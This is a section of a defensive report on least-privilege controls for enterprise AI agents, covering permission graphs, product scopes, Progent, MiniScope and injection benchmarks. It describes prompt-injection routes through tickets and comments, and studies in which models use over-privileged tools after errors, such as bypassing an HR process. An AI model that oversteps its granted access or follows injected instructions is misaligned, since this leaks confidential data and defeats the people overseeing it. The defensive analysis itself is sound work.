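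To calculate the span, the company arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it, and files and queues at the ends of the branches. The lowest common ancestor of two resources is the smallest part of the tree that contains both. If D is its depth, counting the top as zero, the distance between two different resources u and v is:

ultra(u, v) = 2^−(2D+1)

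The distance from a resource to itself is zero. Two resources that share only the top of the tree are 1/2 apart, and each further level they share divides the distance by four. Parisel multiplies this distance by the higher of the two resources' sensitivity factors, which range from 1.00 to 2.00. When agents interact through a shared resource, Φ(U → V) is the largest result across all pairs of a resource U can write and a resource V can read. For agents that message each other directly, Parisel counts everything either agent can do and treats influence as mutual, because a reply can carry an instruction back.

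Suppose the general ticket agent can write only to the IT queue, and the HR agent can now read both that queue and the HR files. IT and HR are separate branches directly below the top of the tree.

1. The ticket agent writes to the queue and the HR agent reads it, so they have a meeting point.
2. The queue and the HR files share only the top of the tree, so D = 0 and the distance is 2^−1 = 0.5.
3. The company gives HR files a factor of 1.75, one of Parisel's values for confidential resources, and the queue a lower one. The span is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875.
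4. With θ = 0.21875, the threshold in Parisel's own example, the span is high enough for an arrow.

The arrow means that anyone who can influence the ticket agent, including a stranger who files a ticket, might influence an agent that can open HR files. Each agent's own list of permissions wouldn't reveal this.

A chain of arrows can link agents indirectly. Suppose the HR agent also writes to an HR notice page, and a planning agent reads that page along with the finance files. If finance files have the same factor of 1.75, this span is also 0.875. The ticket agent is now linked by two arrows in sequence to an agent with access to finance files, although it can't write anywhere the planning agent reads. Parisel counts the permissions of every agent reachable this way as part of the ticket agent's "effective autonomy". Removing the HR agent's access to the IT queue would break the chain.

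The result depends heavily on how the company draws its tree. The table keeps the factor of 1.75 and the threshold fixed but varies how closely the queue and the files are related.

| Depth of the lowest common ancestor | Distance | Span | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.875 | Yes |
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.21875 | Yes, exactly at the threshold |
| 2 | 1/32 | About 0.055 | No |
| 3 | 1/128 | About 0.014 | No |

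If employees file HR questions in a queue that sits beside the HR files two levels down the tree, the graph has no arrow between the two, even though those employees aren't allowed to open the files. Raising the sensitivity factor to its maximum of 2.00 wouldn't change this, because Parisel keeps the range of factors small so that sensitivity never outweighs position in the tree. The tree measures how far apart resources are in the organisation, which doesn't reliably show whether the same people may read them.

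The graph can also omit a simple relay. In the invented company's earlier leak, the digest agent reads only the IT queue and posts to an outside repair firm's portal. The ticket agent writes to that same queue, so the span is the distance from the queue to itself, which is zero. Any positive threshold θ therefore leaves out the arrow between the two agents. Parisel excludes such links deliberately and relies on other controls at the shared resource. A company with only a few agents could set θ to zero, which keeps every link, and have someone review them all.

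Parisel's example uses ten invented agents and is not a field test. It has five links through shared resources, four of which become arrows. Nobody yet knows how many arrows a real company would get, or how many would be worth investigating. The calculation is manageable, since ten agents with 50 permissions each would need at most 225,000 comparisons. Building an accurate tree and choosing the factors would take much more work. The model also ignores the order of events and assigns the same distance to reading a file and deleting it.

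The graph describes what agents could do, so it can't stop a message while they are working. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which was developed for that purpose. It tracks how information moves between agents and tools, and when a path breaks one of the company's rules, it can block the action or ask the user. No attacks succeeded in its benchmark tests, which included confused deputy attacks between agents, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected system. The researchers assumed that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them to, so the tests don't cover accidental leaks. But a rule that blocks every path from HR files to the general queue should also stop accidental leaks along those paths.

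## Narrow permissions in Google Drive, SharePoint, Jira and ServiceNow

Separating agents does little good if one of them can open every file and answer every ticket. Each agent also needs narrow permissions, which a company has to build from the settings in the products it uses.

Microsoft guidance published in July 2026 recommends giving every agent a dedicated identity with a named owner and a written purpose, and designing roles around small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket". Reading and writing should be separate roles. If a job sometimes needs more access, the agent should get it only for a limited time. Every system that receives a request from the agent should check the agent's permissions again instead of trusting the software that passed the request on.

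Microsoft also describes how agents end up with too much access. A team gives an agent a broad read role because it's quick and the job looks harmless. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so someone adds write access, and nobody narrows the original role.

At the invented company, the head of IT support could own the ticket agent's account. The agent needs to read help articles and write draft replies, so it should have a role for each task and no others. Few products have a single setting for this. An agent can usually do only what both its credential's scope and its account's permissions allow, so narrow account permissions can make up for a broad scope.

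### A help folder of 120 files

Most of the 900 files open to all staff have nothing to do with IT support. Suppose 120 of them are help articles in one folder, and the only files the company has published to customers are 30 of those articles.

| What the agent can read | Files | Of these, barred from an ordinary employee's ticket | Of these, barred from a reply to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
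| The whole drive | 1,200 | 300 | 1,170 |
| Everything open to all staff | 900 | 0 | 870 |
| The help folder | 120 | 0 | 90 |
| The published help articles | 30 | 0 | 0 |

For employees' tickets, the smaller set doesn't help under the reader-set rule, because all 900 open files already pass. But if someone accidentally shares a salary file with all staff, the agent still can't read it unless it's in the help folder. The agent also has fewer unrelated documents from which to infer a secret, and an attacker has fewer places to plant an instruction.

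The company can reduce that last risk further by letting only a few IT staff edit the folder. This would be impractical for all 900 files, which belong to many teams. With the smaller set, however, the agent can't answer questions about the other 780 open files, so a person has to answer those questions.

The folder is still too broad for customers because 90 of its 120 files would break the rule. The company could run a second agent for customer tickets, with access to only the 30 published articles.

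### Google Drive: a broad scope and a small membership

Google offers two main scopes for reading Drive files. Google says drive.readonly lets an app "see and download all your Google Drive files", while drive.file covers only the specific files that someone uses with the app. Google classes drive.readonly, but not drive.file, as a restricted scope, and its *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request a restricted scope if their app only handles specific files that users upload, download or delete.

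Neither scope fits the help folder well. With drive.file, someone would first have to use each of the 120 articles, and every new one, with the agent. The scope also lets the agent edit and delete those files, which it never needs to do. With drive.readonly, the agent can't change anything, but it can read every file its account can open.

The company can set the missing limit through the agent's account. Google also uses the name "shared drive" for a team-owned area inside Google Drive with its own members. The company could create one for only the help articles and add the agent's account as a Viewer. Viewers can view all the files but not change them, according to Google's *Store & share files or folders with shared drives*. The agent can use a service account, which has its own email address, and *How to Manage Google Shared Drive Permissions for AI Agent Rooms* explains that an administrator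 can add this address like any other member.

The drive.readonly scope, which covers "all your files", then gives access to 120 files, as long as nobody shares anything else with the account. If an administrator adds the account to a group for all staff, it may gain access to the other 780 open files. The account's owner can check for extra access by listing every file the account can see before the agent starts work.

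A company could instead keep its help articles in a larger shared drive and close the sensitive folders to the agent, using the limited-access folders Google added in February 2025. But someone would have to remember to close each new sensitive folder, whereas an agent with its own small drive starts with no access to anything else.

Google also has an MCP connector for Drive, and its setup instructions include requesting both scopes. If a finance employee at the invented company connected it through her own account, the agent could read all 1,150 files she can open.

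### SharePoint: access to one folder

Programs reach SharePoint files through Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's cloud services. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Graph scope Files.Read.All takes effect as soon as an administrator consents to it. An agent with its own identity can then read every SharePoint file in the company, including the 300 restricted ones.

Microsoft's "Selected" scopes start with no access. An administrator first consents to the scope. Someone then grants the agent a role on a particular site, list, folder or file, and the agent obtains a token that includes the scope. If any step is missing, the agent can't open anything. The role can be read, write, owner or full control, so the agent can have read access to only the help folder, which is all it needs for this part of its job.

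Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) shows how to set this up for a folder. The app can't see other document libraries or search for the site that holds the folder, so a developer may have to hard-code the site's address. That is a small inconvenience for an agent that doesn't need other sites.

A grant on a folder breaks inheritance, so the folder stops taking its permissions from the library around it. If the company later removes a group of contractors from the library, they could keep their access to the folder. A grant on a whole site doesn't cause this problem, so the company could put the help articles on a separate site and use Sites.Selected, the scope for single sites.

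Whoever makes the site grant needs the Sites.FullControl.All scope, which Microsoft admits is "necessarily high". The company should make the grant from an administrator's account and never give the agent that scope.

### Jira: scopes that bundle several actions

Jira's scopes limit what an app can do, while Jira's permissions limit which projects and tickets the app's account can reach. Scopes never override those permissions, according to Atlassian's *Jira scopes for OAuth 2.0 (3LO) and Forge apps*. None of the listed scopes applies to a single project, so the company has to set that limit by giving the agent's account access only to the IT help desk project.

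Atlassian recommends its "classic" scopes wherever they are available. The classic scope for writing to Jira lets an app create, edit, delete and comment on tickets. A classic scope for Jira Service Management combines commenting with approvals, attachments, status changes and adding people to a ticket. The ability to add people matters a lot for leaks because it lets an agent give a new person access to everything already in the customer-visible part of the ticket.

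Atlassian's granular scopes are narrower. Its advice is to use them only when the classic ones won't do, but a company that wants least privilege has good reason to choose them. Even these don't fit every task:

| What the agent needs to do | Narrowest scope | What the scope also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal note | write:request.comment:jira-service-management | Replies to customers, and changes to comments |
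| Create a ticket | write:request:jira-service-management | Changes to existing tickets |
| Mark a ticket as "in progress" | write:request.status:jira-service-management | Other status changes, including closing the ticket |

An agent may need even more access if it uses Jira's general interface instead of the service-desk one. According to a June 2026 answer on Atlassian's community forum, changing a ticket's status through the general interface requires write:issue:jira, the same scope that creates and edits tickets. The narrower service-desk scopes may also be hard to get for a service account, since a user on Atlassian's forum could find only general Jira scopes for one in November 2025.

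No scope limits the agent to the ticket it is working on, either, so it can leak information from other tickets as well as from files. If two sales employees each file a ticket, IT staff can read both, but neither employee can read the other's. The agent may therefore use information from one ticket in an internal note on the other, which only IT staff will see, but not in a reply to the employee.

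Jira can also restrict individual tickets. An issue security level is a list of the people who may view a ticket, and it can be shorter than the list for the project. If an employee reports a colleague's misuse of a laptop, IT could restrict that ticket to two managers, and the agent's account couldn't open it unless someone added the account to the level. The account also shouldn't have permission to change a ticket's security level, because a less restrictive one would expose the whole ticket to more people. Software that compares audiences needs to read the level, and Atlassian has a separate scope for that.

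### Internal notes that the agent can't make public

The most useful limit for a ticket agent would let it write internal notes but not replies to customers. Jira's scopes can't make this distinction. Atlassian's *A Customer Notification was sent from an internal comment* shows that a comment's visibility depends on one value in the request that posts it. If the agent sets that value wrongly, or an injected instruction changes it, the customer sees the comment.

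In Jira Service Management, a role can impose limits that scopes can't. Atlassian's *What are space roles in Jira Service Management?* describes the collaborator role, which is usually for developers and other staff who help the support team. Collaborators can read tickets, add attachments and write internal comments, but they can't reply to customers, create tickets or change a ticket's status. Administrators can't add to these permissions, so an agent whose account has only this role can't send a customer-visible reply, however broad its scope is. Employees who file requests also count as customers, so they can't see internal comments either.

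However, if someone registers a collaborator as a customer and adds it to a ticket as a participant, it can comment through the customer portal, where comments are visible to customers by default, according to Atlassian's *Collaboration between Jira teams*. The company should therefore not register the agent's account as a customer. It should also have the account add a comment and an attachment to a test ticket, then check through a customer's login whether either is visible.

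An agent can use more files for an internal note than for a reply to the customer. Only IT staff read the internal notes on a customer's ticket, so a note can draw on all 120 help articles, while only 30 are safe to use in a reply. An employee then has to decide what to pass on to the customer. Editing the note to make it public is quick, but Jira doesn't email the customer about the change, according to Atlassian's *Customers not receiving email notification when changing internal comment to public comment*. Writing a new reply avoids the missing email and gives the employee a reason to reread the text.

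Atlassian's own MCP connector gives companies fewer choices about scope. Atlassian's *Supported tools* groups creating, editing and commenting on tickets with status changes and attachments, and administrators must allow or block the whole group. Deletion is in a separate group that is off by default. When an administrator allows writing, Atlassian also allows new permissions of the same kind unless the administrator changes the setting, so an agent could gain new abilities between permission reviews. A collaborator account would still limit those abilities because the connector, according to Atlassian, never exceeds the account's permissions.

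### ServiceNow: the opposite arrangement for notes

ServiceNow also has two kinds of comment, called comments and work notes. USC, a university that uses ServiceNow, tells its staff that customers can see comments but not work notes. According to ServiceNow's *Journal fields*, any user can write comments, but only users with an ITIL role (staff who work on tickets) can write work notes.

In Jira, a weak account can write only internal notes, but in ServiceNow it can write only comments that customers can see. This makes least privilege awkward in ServiceNow, because the invented company would need to give its agent the stronger role to write work notes, then find another way to stop it from posting comments. The company could give the agent a tool that writes only to the work notes field and remove its general tool for updating records. Microsoft's guidance recommends this kind of approved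 tool list, but the list works only if the agent has no other way to use its account.

An agent that creates tickets can leak data even if it never comments on them. A post on the ServiceNow Community forum points out that an incident's short description is visible to the person who reported it, everyone on its watch list and all ITIL users. It advises keeping sensitive details out of that field. A short description such as "Remove access for employee leaving Friday" could reveal a resignation even to people who don't open the ticket.

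For agents that run outside ServiceNow, OAuth scopes limit which programming interfaces an app can call. Singh, a ServiceNow employee, explains that an administrator can use them to give an app read-only access to the Table API, the general interface to ServiceNow's records. These scopes don't limit which tables the app can read. A ServiceNow Community post describes another control that can restrict an account to one table, such as incidents, even if the account has the administrator role. But that control applies only to accounts that log in with Basic Authentication, which sends a username and password with each request, and the post advises against encouraging that method.

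The company would probably do better to use OAuth and limit the tables through the account's roles. It should also keep the default setting that blocks interfaces outside the app's scope, because without it the app can call any interface that nobody has assigned to a scope.

ServiceNow's own agents have a further control. An agent that runs as a "dynamic user" would normally inherit all the roles of whoever starts it. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes a way to reduce these to the roles that are also on an approved list:

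roles(agent) = roles(user) ∩ approved roles

Role masking would have helped in AppOmni's demonstration. With only the ITIL role approved, the agents presumably couldn't have made another user an administrator. They could probably still have copied one ticket into another, because ITIL staff normally work with both. ServiceNow requires masking for dynamic users, but an administrator can override it by ticking "allow all roles", according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*.

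Role masking isn't available for an agent that runs as an "AI user", ServiceNow's name for a service identity, so the agent always has every role assigned to its account. A separate access list controls who can start the agent, but according to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, it doesn't affect what the agent can do once running.

### The agent's own account or the user's

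Vendors' advice on agent identity seems to conflict. Microsoft's July guidance recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, but its SharePoint documentation recommends delegated access where possible. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* gives an agent a subset of its user's permissions and never any separate authority.

These positions are compatible if an agent has its own identity but borrows its permissions. SharePoint works this way when a user is present. It gives the agent only the access that the agent and the user both have:

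files(agent working for user) = files granted to the agent ∩ files the user can open

At the invented company, this lets the agent read 120 files for every employee, the same number as with a service identity. The two differ if an administrator mistakenly grants the agent the whole drive instead of the help folder. A service identity can then read all 1,200 files for anyone who files a ticket, while a delegated agent working for a sales employee can read only 900.

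In the ticketing tool, though, delegated identity gives this agent the wrong permissions. With an IT employee's permissions, it could reply to customers and edit or delete comments. A sales employee who files a ticket has too little access, because he can't write internal notes. A collaborator account fits the job better than either employee's permissions. It also works at night, when a ticket may arrive while nobody is logged in to delegate permissions.

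A service identity is the better choice for this agent in both systems, as long as its permissions stay narrow. Every employee can already open all 120 help articles, so nobody can use the agent to get a file they couldn't open themselves. This removes the confused deputy problem for files, though the agent can still read other people's tickets. If the company later wants answers from finance files, it should use delegated identity for those files and keep the answers in a queue that only finance can read.

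A service identity makes it harder to tell who caused an action. Microsoft recommends that logs record the agent's identity, the role it used and the person it acted for, if any. It also warns against sharing one secret among several agents, because the company then can't tell which agent acted or shut off one without the others. NVIDIA keeps credentials in a separate program that makes each call for the agent, so an injected instruction can't get the agent to paste its password into a ticket.

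### Temporary access and repeated checks

Suppose the agent has to close 300 abandoned tickets every January. Collaborators can't close tickets, and giving the agent a stronger role all year would be excessive. Under Microsoft's guidance, the company would grant the stronger role only for that job and remove it afterward. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

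The expiry may take some work to arrange. In SharePoint, for example, an administrator ends the agent's access by deleting the grant or revoking the scope. If the company opens a second folder to the agent for an afternoon, it should schedule the deletion at the same time. An administrator can do this by hand a few times a year but not for every ticket, so researchers have built systems that grant permissions automatically for each task.

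Microsoft's advice to check permissions again in every system is easiest to follow when each system applies its own rules. Jira, for example, checks an account's project permissions regardless of the app's scope. But when an agent uses Atlassian's connector to fetch data linked from GitLab or Azure DevOps, the connector applies the user's Jira permissions instead of the permissions in those tools. Someone who can open a Jira ticket might therefore see details of a code change that GitLab wouldn't show them. The connector also applies Jira permissions to linked GitHub data, and Atlassian says users can retrieve only what they see on the Jira ticket.

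Repeated checks still don't compare who can read a ticket with who can read a file. Microsoft partly addresses this by recommending tools that analyse an agent's permissions together.

### What human approval can catch

NVIDIA's baseline for ticketing tools allows an agent to search, read and draft an update, but requires a person to review the update before the agent changes a ticket's state, assigns it or closes it. NVIDIA also requires review for any write action and whenever the agent handles untrusted data, so a person has to review even a summary of a stranger's ticket.

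An internal note is a convenient place for a draft, but saving one there is a write to the ticketing tool, and others can read it immediately. If the digest agent from the earlier example can read internal notes, it may send the draft to the repair firm before anyone has reviewed it. The company should block other agents from reading these notes or keep drafts outside the ticketing tool until someone approves them.

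Reviewers can also make mistakes, but there is little direct evidence of how often they miss a leak in an agent's draft. A related problem has occurred in Jira Service Management with comments that people write themselves. Jehan explains in *Changes to transition screen comment behaviour in Jira Service Management* that support staff had accidentally sent customers comments meant for their own team, because they hadn't realised that the form for changing a ticket's status made comments public by default. Atlassian changed the default to an internal note. These were complaints, so they don't show how often the mistake happens, but they do show that people can misjudge the audience even when they know what the comment contains.

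Leaks may also be too rare to keep a reviewer alert. At the five or six leaks per 1,000 tickets estimated earlier for the invented company, a reviewer would see about 180 drafts for each leak. The table shows how many leaks would get through at different levels of attention.

| Share of leaks the reviewer catches | Leaks that remain per 10,000 tickets |
|---|---|
| None | About 56 |
| 50% | About 28 |
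| 90% | About 6 |
| 99% | About 1 |

Reviewing 10,000 tickets would also take about 167 hours at one minute each. Limiting the agent to the help folder would prevent all 56 of these leaks without any review, because each leak requires the agent to have access to restricted files.

The company has published only 30 of its 120 help articles, so if each draft reply to a customer drew on one article at random, three out of four would use an unpublished one. The reviewer would have to reject or rewrite most drafts, and might start to approve them without checking. It would also be hard to tell from the text alone which articles are published. The draft could list its sources and mark each one "staff only" or "published", but giving the agent only the published articles is more reliable.

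Approval is more useful for catching mistakes that permissions can't prevent, such as a wrong answer based on an article the agent is allowed to read. An IT employee might immediately notice a false support number. The company could require review where a mistake would do the most harm, such as in replies about passwords or requests to close a security ticket.

Jira's project roles let the company give the agent different permissions for employees' and customers' tickets by keeping them in separate projects. In the employee project, the agent could have the fuller support role with a comment-only scope and answer routine questions by itself, using the 120 articles. That scope would also allow it to answer questions about passwords, so the company would need to send sensitive requests to a third project, where the agent's account is only a collaborator. The agent would have the same role in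 the customer project, where a person would write every reply.

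## Permissions granted task by task in Progent and MiniScope

Even with only the help folder and a collaborator account in Jira, the invented company's ticket agent has more access than most tickets require. To answer a question about a jammed printer, it might need the ticket and 12 articles on printers, but it can read all 120 help articles and every ticket in a queue that might hold 300 open tickets.

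A fixed role must cover every task the agent might do, so it is too wide for most of them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 2026) give the example of a coding agent with a common type of GitHub access token. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, but a token limited to those would be too narrow for the user's next task, fixing a failed build.

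The agent could start with few permissions and ask its user for more, but users may stop checking the requests. The same paper cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission requests, though many of those may have been reasonable.

Two research systems, Progent and MiniScope, work out the permissions for each task automatically and ask a person only when the agent needs more.

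### How Progent checks a tool call

Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules, called a policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) gives each rule four parts: whether it allows or forbids a call, the tool it covers, conditions on the tool's arguments (the values the agent fills in, such as a ticket number), and what happens if Progent blocks the call.

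Each rule covers one tool, so the printer question takes three. The tool names here are invented, and the part about blocked calls is left out:

```
allow read_ticket when { ticket == "IT-4127" }
allow read_file   when { folder == "Help/Printers" }
allow add_comment when { ticket == "IT-4127" and visibility == "internal" }
```

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read an article in the printer folder | Allowed |
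| Read an article in the password folder | Blocked |
| Write an internal note on IT-4127 | Allowed |
| Write a customer-visible reply on IT-4127 | Blocked |
| Read or comment on IT-4128 | Blocked |

Progent applies "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks every call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message with the reason. By default, it returns the error message, which lets the agent continue with tools it is allowed to use.

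These rules limit the agent to one ticket and keep its comments internal, which Jira's scopes can't do. Both limits depend on the arguments in the agent's tool calls, which many agents' software doesn't check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, control each call it makes.

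A Progent rule can check only the arguments a tool takes. If the drive connector identifies files by number instead of folder, the policy has to list the numbers of all 12 printer articles. Progent can also check only the calls it receives. A company can run it as a separate proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the agent.

### Who writes the rules

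A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. It does this before reading any files, emails or other outside content, so an attacker can't use that content to influence the policy. Shi and colleagues assume that the request itself is harmless.

That assumption may not hold in a help desk, where the request may be a ticket from a stranger. If the model wrote the policy from the ticket's text, an attacker could ask for the permissions an attack required. The company should instead base the policy on an IT employee's instruction, such as "answer IT-4127 from the printer articles". *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent with the same safeguard, in which the software sets the upper limit on a task's permissions before the model can read any repository text or tool output.

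The first policy may turn out to be wrong once the agent starts work. After each call, a model first decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. Progent then compares the two with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only if:

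A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In Progent, the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval, whatever the model proposes. If a printer article refers to the scanner folder, for example, adding that folder would allow calls that the old policy blocked, so the change needs approval. Restricting the agent to a single printer article would only remove permissions, so Progent would make that change immediately.

The company can send each approval request to a person, refuse them all or accept them all. It can also write general rules that apply to every task and override the model's policy. A rule that forbids access to HR files would hold even if the model's policy allowed it. But a rule that lets the agent read the whole drive would override the policy's limit to the printer folder.

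### How MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes

MiniScope chooses among the scopes that services already offer. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a process with five steps:

1. MiniScope uses each service's documentation to list the methods, or individual operations, that each scope allows.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If one scope allows everything another does and more, it goes above the other.
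3. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all.
4. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks. The user can allow them always, once or for the current session, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and adds the user's real credentials only if the call passes. The agent never holds those credentials.

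The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. If x(v) is 1 when the solver selects scope v and 0 when it doesn't, the solver minimises:

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

subject to the condition that at least one selected scope covers each call in the plan.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately wouldn't always give the best result. Suppose an agent needs to list tickets and read comments, and a ticketing tool offers three scopes:

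| Scope | Methods it allows | Lists tickets | Reads comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | No |
| B | 4 | No | Yes |
| C | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Scope A is the narrowest for listing tickets and scope B is the narrowest for reading comments, but their combined weight is 7. Scope C covers both calls and has a weight of 5, so the solver selects C. Such choices are common in practice. Zhu and colleagues found more than one way to authorize 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar.

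However, the set with the fewest methods isn't always the safest, because deleting a ticket and listing tickets each count as one method. A developer can weight the methods differently to reflect this, but then the answer depends on the developer's judgement. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best answer.

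A bigger problem for the ticket agent is that MiniScope counts the methods a scope allows, not the data it covers. One Google Calendar scope covers events the user owns and another covers public events, but MiniScope treats them as equivalent because they allow the same methods. It would also treat a scope for 12 files as equivalent to one for 1,200 if both allowed the same methods. MiniScope can't create a scope that a service doesn't offer, so it can't limit the agent to one Jira ticket. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of OAuth, which can authorise an agent to transfer money but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob.

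MiniScope is still useful for finding unnecessary permissions. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested in 2025 with those their advertised functions required, and found six connectors that requested more than they needed. For instance, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading but requested permission to change and delete emails. Its scopes allowed 50 methods, when 32 would have been enough.

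### What each system achieves and costs

Researchers often test attacks and defences on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for agents. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's, and the attacker's instruction is in an email, file or other content the agent reads. The user might want a summary of unread emails, while the attacker wants the agent to send calendar events to an outside server. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the tasks cover banking, travel, Slack and an office workspace that includes cloud storage. Software then checks what the agent did, such as whether it transferred money or sent an email, so the tests don't need a language model to judge the result.

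On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% when every request for more permissions was approved automatically. The agent completed about as many of its users' tasks as before. The share was 2.5% when the first policy was never updated, and zero when a careful human reviewed the requests. For Claude Sonnet 4, which was already more resistant, Progent reduced the share from 6.8% to 0.5%.

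Shi and colleagues compared Progent, which checks the arguments of tool calls, with a defence that removes whole tools before a task starts. The other defence stopped fewer attacks and hurt the agent's work more, because it had to either block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

On ASB, another set of tests with ten kinds of agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

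The AgentDojo result is better evidence about limiting what an agent does than what it reads, because Shi and colleagues used a general rule that always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools. A company that wants to limit which files its agent opens can't assume the same success. AgentDojo's four areas also don't include a help desk. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which other people's instructions are sometimes helpful. Tickets contain many such instructions, so results on AgentDyn may be a better guide for a ticketing agent.

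Zhu and colleagues measured different things: how small MiniScope's permission sets were, how much time it took and how often it interrupted the user.

| | Progent | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.9% → 1.0% on AgentDojo; 70.3% → 3.9% on ASB | No figure |
| Tasks completed | About the same | No figure |
| Running time | No figure | Up to about 7% longer |
| Need for approval | 6% of policy updates | 18% to 60% of user requests |

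The approval rates aren't comparable because one request can lead to several policy updates. MiniScope's rate comes from a simulation of three months of Gmail use and depends on how readily the user chooses "always allow".

MiniScope is much faster than asking a language model to choose the scopes. On tasks involving several apps, an unprotected agent took 4.91 seconds, MiniScope took 5.23 seconds and the version with a language model took 20.50 seconds. The extra model calls also cost about $0.063 per request. These times exclude the wait for a user's decision.

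### Do models choose the weaker tool by themselves?

A company might not need such systems if its agent always chose the least powerful tool that worked. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. The ordinary tools could return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

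Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In tasks where the powerful tool exposed more data than necessary, the closest match to a leak from a shared drive, rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

Errors made models much more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

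Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce their use of unnecessarily powerful tools. It made Qwen2.5-7B much safer on a test of harmful tasks, but the model's rate of using such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at this problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose tools better when they know how powerful each one is. They ran the test in October on eight models, using the same 544 tasks. In one task, an agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal HR process, or it can write directly to the employee database and bypass the usual checks. The researchers added a label to each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10" for the HR process and "administer, cost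 8/10" for the direct database write. They also tried instructing the models to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors.

The labels had the largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

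With labels alone, the model mostly tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one, even though every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt. The instruction to retry more often led it to finish safely. Labels that gave only a tool's response time didn't reduce early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models, so the information about privilege mattered.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks when it received nothing extra. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A help desk could accept this because an employee can take over.

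Newer models may show more restraint, but the researchers recommend using labels alongside enforced limits, not in place of them. The results also suggest that a ticket agent is most likely to overreach when a tool temporarily fails. If the tool for reading the help folder stops working for a few minutes, the model may turn to one that searches the whole drive. Progent would block that call under the three sample rules.

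### Chrome's lists of sites for each task

Google has built a version of task-by-task permissions into Gemini in Chrome, which can browse websites and act on them for a user. That user may be signed in to email, a bank and an employer's systems at the same time. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design with two lists of sites for each task. The agent can only read sites on the first list, but it can also click and type on sites on the second. Data from any listed site can go only to sites on the second list.

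When the agent tries to add a site, a separate component decides whether the site is relevant to the task. That component doesn't see web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, a protection that Rovo lacked when PromptArmor tested it.

The first version tracked only the second list. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, from the University of Washington, found that Chrome with Gemini and several other browsers had the conditions for a successful prompt injection to steal data across sites.

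Chrome's lists are also much coarser than Progent's rules. If the ticket agent worked through Chrome, the drive would be on the list of sites it can read and the ticketing tool on the list of sites it can act on. The agent could then read any file its user can open and copy it into any ticket its user can edit.

### Can an attacker mislead the model that sets permissions?

The main objection to Progent is that a language model writes its policy, and attackers can mislead language models. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen its limits when a tool returns malicious text.

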